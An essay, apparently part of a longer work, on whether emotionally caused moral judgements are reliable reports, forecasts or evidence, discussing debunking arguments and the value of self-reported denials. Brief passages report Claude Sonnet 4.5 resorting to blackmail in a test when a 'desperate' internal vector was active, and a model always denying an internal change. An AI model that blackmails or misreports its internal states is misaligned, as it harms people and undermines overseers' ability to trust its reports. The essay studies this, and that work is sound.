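Suppose Marta tells her director, "Anyone who takes credit for a junior colleague's work should lose the project." The director might treat this as a report of what Marta believes, a prediction of how she will act, or evidence of what is right. The statement can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another.

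### Report, forecast and evidence

A hidden emotional cause gives the least reason to doubt a person's report of what they believe. Marta does think that Tom should lose the project, whatever led her to think so. Similarly, a man who has forgotten the dog that bit him as a toddler is still right when he says he is afraid of dogs.

Her general rule is more doubtful. If anger produced her verdict on Tom and she came up with the rule to explain it, she may never have held the rule. The director could test this by asking her to judge a stranger in another branch who did the same thing.

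A forecast based on someone's stated values goes wrong when the feeling behind the judgement is absent. If Marta's harshness came from the phone call, she may be ready to let Tom off by Thursday. If it came from her old resentment about the promotion, she will go on condemning Tom but might forgive Priya for the same offence. People can still forecast well when they are wrong about what drives their judgements. Suppose Marta gets angry whenever a senior colleague exploits a junior one, but believes that she is calmly applying a rule. The rule will predict her verdicts about as well as the anger would.

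| Source of Marta's harshness | Does she hold the view? | Will she judge the same way later? | Is her verdict evidence of what Tom deserves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover anger from the phone call | Yes, for now | Probably not | Hardly |
| Old resentment about the promotion | Yes | Yes with Tom, perhaps not with others | Hardly |
| Anger on the analyst's behalf | Yes | Probably, in similar cases | Possibly |

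The director hears the same sentence in all three cases, and Marta may not know which one she is in.

When a language model states its values, people usually care most about whether the statement predicts its behaviour. A model might say in an ordinary conversation that it would never blackmail anyone, but that is a poor prediction if its conduct changes with its internal state, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did in the blackmail test. The statement needn't be a lie, since it may accurately describe what the model does when nothing activates the "desperate" vector.

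### The debunking argument

Whether Marta's verdict is evidence of what Tom deserves is a harder question, and philosophers have mostly discussed it in terms of debunking arguments. A debunking argument claims that a belief loses its justification because of how it was caused. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give a general form for such arguments, which looks like this in Marta's case:

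1. Marta's belief that Tom should lose the project rests mainly on leftover anger at her landlord.
2. Anger at a landlord is no guide to what Tom deserves.
3. So Marta's belief is unjustified.

Tom may well deserve to lose the project, and Marta may know facts that would justify saying so, but her belief isn't based on those facts. She should therefore suspend judgement until she has thought about Tom again.

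The argument also depends on the word "mainly." If the anger only made Marta a little surer, she should lower her confidence slightly but needn't drop the belief. If only the penalty depended on the anger, the argument undermines only her view about the project.

Kumar and May add that people arguably lose their justification only if they know about the bad influence, or ought to know. Marta doesn't know that the landlord affected her, so on this view her belief may be perfectly reasonable. But the co-worker who overheard the call knows she was angry. Listeners can have a reason to discount what a speaker says even when she isn't to blame for the hidden influence.

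Ronald Dworkin rejected this way of arguing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked readers to imagine learning that selfish psychological processes had caused their beliefs about justice, and said this would be no reason to give them up. "Your opinion is one about justice, not about your own psychological processes," he wrote. Marta could likewise tell the co-worker that she is talking about Tom, not her landlord.

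Dworkin is right that a fact about Marta's mind doesn't by itself settle anything about Tom. The argument also needs its second premise, a moral claim that is easy to accept but that no psychologist could establish by experiment. The encyclopedia compares such cases to a faulty scientific instrument. If a kitchen scale gives a higher reading whenever the oven is on, a cook should stop trusting it, even though she hasn't learned what the flour really weighs. Psychologists can find out what influences a moral judgement, but people have to use their own moral judgement to decide which influences count as faults.

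### How much a debunker can hope to undermine

Greene and Peter Singer both use debunking arguments against deontological judgements as a class, including the judgement that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Singer points out that for most of human evolution people could only hurt each other at close range. He thinks they evolved a strong emotional reaction to that kind of violence, but not to throwing a switch. He sees no moral difference between a way of killing that was possible a million years ago and one that became possible two hundred years ago. He concludes that the reaction carries no moral weight, and that one death is still better than five.

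May objects that arguments on this scale face a dilemma, because an influence rarely turns out to be both clearly irrelevant to morality and strong enough to have a large effect on many judgements.

Disgust at a bad smell has nothing to do with whether embezzlement is wrong, but it hardly changes what people think of embezzlement. Disgust at a corrupt politician may have a larger effect, but it is a response to the corruption. The order and wording of questions are also morally irrelevant, and they do affect some judgements. But Kumar and May cite an analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton which found that about 80 per cent of moral intuitions stayed the same when researchers changed the order or wording, even though she left out studies that had found no effect. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of similar experiments, concludes that order effects are probably real but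 mostly confined to difficult cases.

In the footbridge case, Greene argues that people object to pushing the man partly because it uses muscular force, which seems morally irrelevant. Kumar and May reply that force makes a large difference only when the agent also does something active and intends the harm. Together, these features come close to what lawyers call battery, and it is far from obvious that battery is morally irrelevant. Kumar and May also point out that even if there were no good reason to treat the switch and footbridge cases differently, people could fix the inconsistency by refusing to throw the switch.

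Greene has another argument that doesn't depend on force. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera. Emotional reactions are like the automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning is like manual mode, which is slow but can deal with anything. Greene has since argued that automatic reactions work well only for problems people have enough evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with. He says it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they gave reliable answers to unfamiliar problems.

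That principle is hard to dispute but difficult to apply, because somebody has to decide which problems are unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises this part of Greene's argument. Greene suggests that if two people know all the facts and still disagree about what to do, the problem is probably an unfamiliar one. But Marta and Priya could disagree about Tom just because one of them resents him and the other plays football with him, and taking credit for someone else's work is a very familiar office problem. Kumar and May accept that some automatic reactions may serve people badly today, such as intuitions about property that get in the way of dealing with extreme inequality. But they don't think this casts doubt on, for example, the intuition that slavery is an affront to a person's autonomy.

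May's dilemma seems to me a good reason to doubt that psychologists will debunk deontology as a whole.

This doesn't protect Marta, though, because the dilemma only affects arguments against large and varied classes of judgement. May accepts that narrower arguments can succeed, and an argument about a single verdict on one afternoon is very narrow.

### Treating like cases alike

Kumar and May recommend a narrower method, which compares two similar cases. If someone judges the cases differently only because of a morally irrelevant difference between them, she isn't justified in holding both judgements.

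Kumar and May use the example of a 2011 study of parole decisions in Israel by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges granted parole to roughly 65 per cent of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. Many people concluded that hungry judges are too harsh, but Kumar and May argue that the judges could equally have been too lenient after eating, since the figures show only that they treated similar cases differently. The cases may not have been similar, though. Other researchers objected that their order wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely get parole, tended to come just before the breaks.

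Suppose that last month, on a calm day, Marta learned that a man called Jonas had done exactly what Tom did, and she only told him off. If she now discovers that anger explains the difference, she has to change one of the two verdicts, but she can't tell from that alone which one. The calm verdict may be the wrong one. Perhaps she let Jonas off because she didn't care enough that day, and she needed some anger to see how badly he had treated his analyst.

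She also has to be careful about what counts as a similar case. Kumar and May give the example of someone who supports affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones. One could describe the difference as skin colour, which sounds irrelevant, or as a history of mistreatment, which doesn't.

### Feelings as a source of moral knowledge

The discussion so far has mostly treated feeling as a reason for suspicion. Some philosophers, however, think that people come to know right from wrong through their feelings. If so, an emotional source is no reason to distrust a stated value.

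Prinz's view has this consequence. If condemning an act consists in having a sentiment against it, every moral judgement has an emotional source, including the good ones. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out the argument that Prinz and Hanno Sauer give:

1. Moral judgement requires emotion.
2. Emotion is enough for moral judgement.
3. If both are true, moral judgements consist of emotions.
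4. So moral judgements consist of emotions.

Eggers thinks the evidence for the first two claims is weak. Much of the case for the first rests on psychopaths, who in one study failed to distinguish moral rules from conventions such as table manners. But a follow-up by the same researcher only partly reproduced this result. The psychopaths' mistake in the original study was also unexpected, because they treated conventions as moral rules. That looks more like odd moral judgement than a lack of it. Eggers also argues that the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both claims were true, because two things can always occur together, as hearts and kidneys do in mammals, without one consisting of the other.

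Even if Prinz is right, people need some way to tell good moral judgements from bad ones. Sauer answers that moral judgements are "educated intuitions", meaning emotions a person could endorse on reflection if she were fully informed and rational. Marta's anger about the analyst could pass that test, but her anger about the deposit couldn't, at least as a response to Tom.

Other philosophers compare emotions to perception. On this view, fear presents something as dangerous and anger presents something as a wrong, much as sight presents a tomato as red. People can therefore trust their anger, as they trust their sight, unless they have a reason to doubt it. But it makes sense to ask someone why she is angry and whether she ought to be, but not to ask what justifies her in seeing a tomato as red. If anger needs a justification, perhaps whatever justifies the anger, such as the fact that Tom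 left out the analyst's name, also justifies the judgement.

May (2018) makes a related point in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*. Anger at someone who has stolen a wallet is so closely bound up with the belief that the thief had no excuse that it is very hard to tell which led to the verdict. May thinks emotions help by drawing attention to facts that matter. If anger only points Marta to facts, she can wait until she has calmed down and check whether they support her, but if anger is a kind of perception, she may see less when she is calm.

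### Well-trained feelings

Perception is trustworthy partly because eyes work well, so a defender of emotion has to explain why feelings would be good at detecting wrongs. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that the brain's emotional system learns flexibly from experience rather than reacting in fixed ways to certain triggers. People's feelings come to reflect things they know but can't easily put into words. After twenty years in offices, Marta might be angered by something in how Tom phrased his report and be right about what the phrasing means, without being able to say what in it angered her.

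How good such feelings are depends on the experiences that shaped them. Kumar and May describe a child whose parents punish her whenever she makes them angry. Annoying someone isn't the same as doing wrong, but the child will still learn a good deal about morality if her parents get angry mainly when people lie, steal or hurt others. She will learn something other than morality if what angers them is mainly being contradicted. Either way, she may grow up with strong feelings about how to behave and no memory of where they came from.

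In a reply to Railton, Greene (2017) suggests that some intuitions people experience as duty may only reflect the limits of emotional learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that a sophisticated learning system can still give untrustworthy results, so philosophers who appeal to an intuition should say why it deserves trust. That seems right, and it applies outside philosophy too. Marta seldom finds out whether her harsh verdicts were fair, so her feelings may have rarely been corrected despite plenty of practice.

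On all these views, an emotional source is a fault only if the feeling doesn't fit its object. Anger fits if it is in proportion to a wrong somebody has done. Leftover anger at the landlord may fit the landlord, but it carries no information about Tom, because it would have been the same whatever he had done. Anger about the analyst could at least carry such information. Incidental and integral feelings therefore differ in kind, not just in strength.

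Integral feelings can still be a bad fit. A snob's disgust at a colleague's accent is a response to the accent, but the accent doesn't warrant it. Daniel Kelly argues that disgust is especially prone to false alarms, because it evolved to protect people from disease, and it is safer to avoid clean food than to eat contaminated food. Marta's resentment about the promotion is hard to classify, because it is about Tom but has nothing to do with the report.

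A person's verdict can deserve trust even when her explanation of it doesn't. Suppose Marta insists that she judged Tom purely by reason, when in fact a fitting anger led her to the verdict. Her verdict may still be right, even though she is wrong about how she reached it. Something similar could be true of a language model. The "afraid" vector that responded to dangerous doses of a painkiller carried information about the danger, so a judgement that depended on it wouldn't be unreliable for that reason, even if the model denied having any such state.

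### Causes that a person would reject as reasons

The philosopher John Doris, who worked with Cameron and Payne on emotion differentiation, challenged the idea that people govern themselves by consciously reflecting on what to think and do in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). To govern themselves this way, people would need to know fairly well what moves them.

Doris calls a cause of someone's behaviour a defeater if she wouldn't accept it as a reason for what she did if she knew about it. Marta would never say, "Tom should lose the project because my landlord kept my deposit." If that is nevertheless why she condemned Tom, then on the reflective view she wasn't really exercising her agency. Doris argues that psychologists have found many such causes, and that because people rarely notice them, they are hard to rule out in any particular case. If so, people are seldom entitled to assume that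 a judgement came from reflection.

Unlike a debunking argument, which concerns whether Marta's judgement is justified, Doris's argument concerns whether the judgement is properly hers. It therefore casts doubt even on treating her words as a report of what she values.

One reply is that most of these influences are small, as the disgust experiments suggest. Doris answers that small influences can add up, and that an effect can be small on average but still decisive for somebody. Both points are true, but an influence that leaves a verdict unchanged is a poor reason to say that the verdict isn't Marta's own. The argument is strongest when her judgement depends on the defeater, and it will seldom depend on a small influence.

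Another reply is that a hidden cause need not undermine a judgement. If Marta learned that an unnoticed concern for junior staff had led to her verdict, she might be pleased. People can also respond to good reasons without reflecting on them. An experienced driver may brake before she can say what she saw, and we would still consider the braking her own doing.

Doris still believes in agency. He thinks people exercise it when their actions express their values, and that they work out those values largely by talking to each other, often with the help of inaccurate explanations. Suppose Marta explains her harshness by saying that she stands up for junior staff. Her judgement of Tom actually came from the phone call. But her colleagues remember what she said, and a month later she feels obliged to defend a trainee against a friend of hers. By then she does hold the value, and her statement has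 become a good way to predict how she will act.

The same process can also entrench a bad value. If Marta had explained her harshness by saying that people only learn from severe punishments, her colleagues might have held her to that instead. A value that began as a confabulation can come to describe a person and predict their behaviour very well without becoming better evidence of what is right.

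### What a denial is worth

When the co-worker asks whether the phone call affected her, Marta says no. How much should this change his mind?

It depends on how often people say no when they were influenced, compared with when they weren't. As an invented example, suppose that leftover anger influenced the judgements of 100 people and didn't influence those of another 100.

| | Influenced | Not influenced |
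|---|---|---|
| Deny the influence | 60 | 80 |
| Admit the influence | 40 | 20 |

Before Marta answers, the co-worker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the anger influenced her. Of the 140 people who deny being influenced, 60 were, so her denial should lower his estimate to 60/140, or about 43 per cent. If she had admitted it, his estimate should have risen to 40/60, or about 67 per cent. Her denial is weak evidence, and if he had started out 90 per cent sure that she was influenced, it should have lowered his estimate only to about 87 per cent.

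Asking her again wouldn't help much. If she denies the influence three times, she is probably repeating the same explanation of herself, so the co-worker can't count her denials as three separate pieces of evidence. A more tactful question might not help either, because if it leads more people to say yes whether or not they were influenced, a yes becomes less informative.

Suppose a system denies being influenced 98 times in 100 when it was influenced, and 99 times in 100 when it wasn't. A denial then lowers a 50 per cent estimate that it was influenced to only 49.7 per cent. The unmodified Qwen2.5-32B was an extreme case, because it always gave Ferrara the answer that nothing had changed. Such a denial isn't evidence that the model was influenced, either.

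On the same figures, one of the system's rare admissions would raise the estimate to 67 per cent, as Marta's would. But that depends on the difference between admission rates of two in 100 and one in 100, which would take thousands of trials to measure reliably. Researchers can run that many on a model, but nobody knows the corresponding rates for people judging colleagues after a quarrel. Those rates probably vary with the person, the feeling and how embarrassing it would be to say yes.

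### Checking without relying on self-report

The co-worker can combine Marta's denial with other evidence. Suppose a second colleague, who also saw her after the call, thinks the anger affected her, and that observers like him say this in 70 per cent of cases where it is true and 40 per cent where it isn't. If his opinion is independent of her denial, the estimate rises from 43 per cent to about 57. But his opinion adds evidence only if he bases it on what he saw, rather than on hearing the co-worker's theory and finding it plausible. Observers also have their own feelings about the people they observe, and they were less accurate than the choosers in the research on homes and films.

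The most direct check is to change the feeling and keep the facts the same. Marta could write down what she knows about Tom, wait until the anger has gone, and judge him again from her notes. If she is now much milder, her first verdict probably depended on the anger. If she isn't, the result is harder to interpret, because she will remember what she said and may want to be consistent. A better check would be to give the notes, without Tom's name, to a manager who has never met him. That would also exclude her resentment about the promotion, which waiting would not remove. But she would learn more about what Tom deserves than about what had influenced her own verdict.

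Marta can also check her record, which would show a habit of being harsher after quarrels. But she might miss a bias that never varies. If she is always hard on Tom, her verdicts on him will be consistent, and the problem will show only when she compares them with her verdicts on other people.

These checks are easier to run on language models. Researchers can give a model the same case many times while adding or removing an emotion vector, and the model won't remember its earlier answers. They can also use a probe to look inside the model, as Ferrara did.

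A probe can show that a state is present, but the model's verdict might be the same without it, so researchers still have to change the state and see whether the verdict changes. Even if it does, Peiris's worry remains that the vector represents the situation and not a feeling about it, and a model that represents the situation differently may have good reason to judge it differently.
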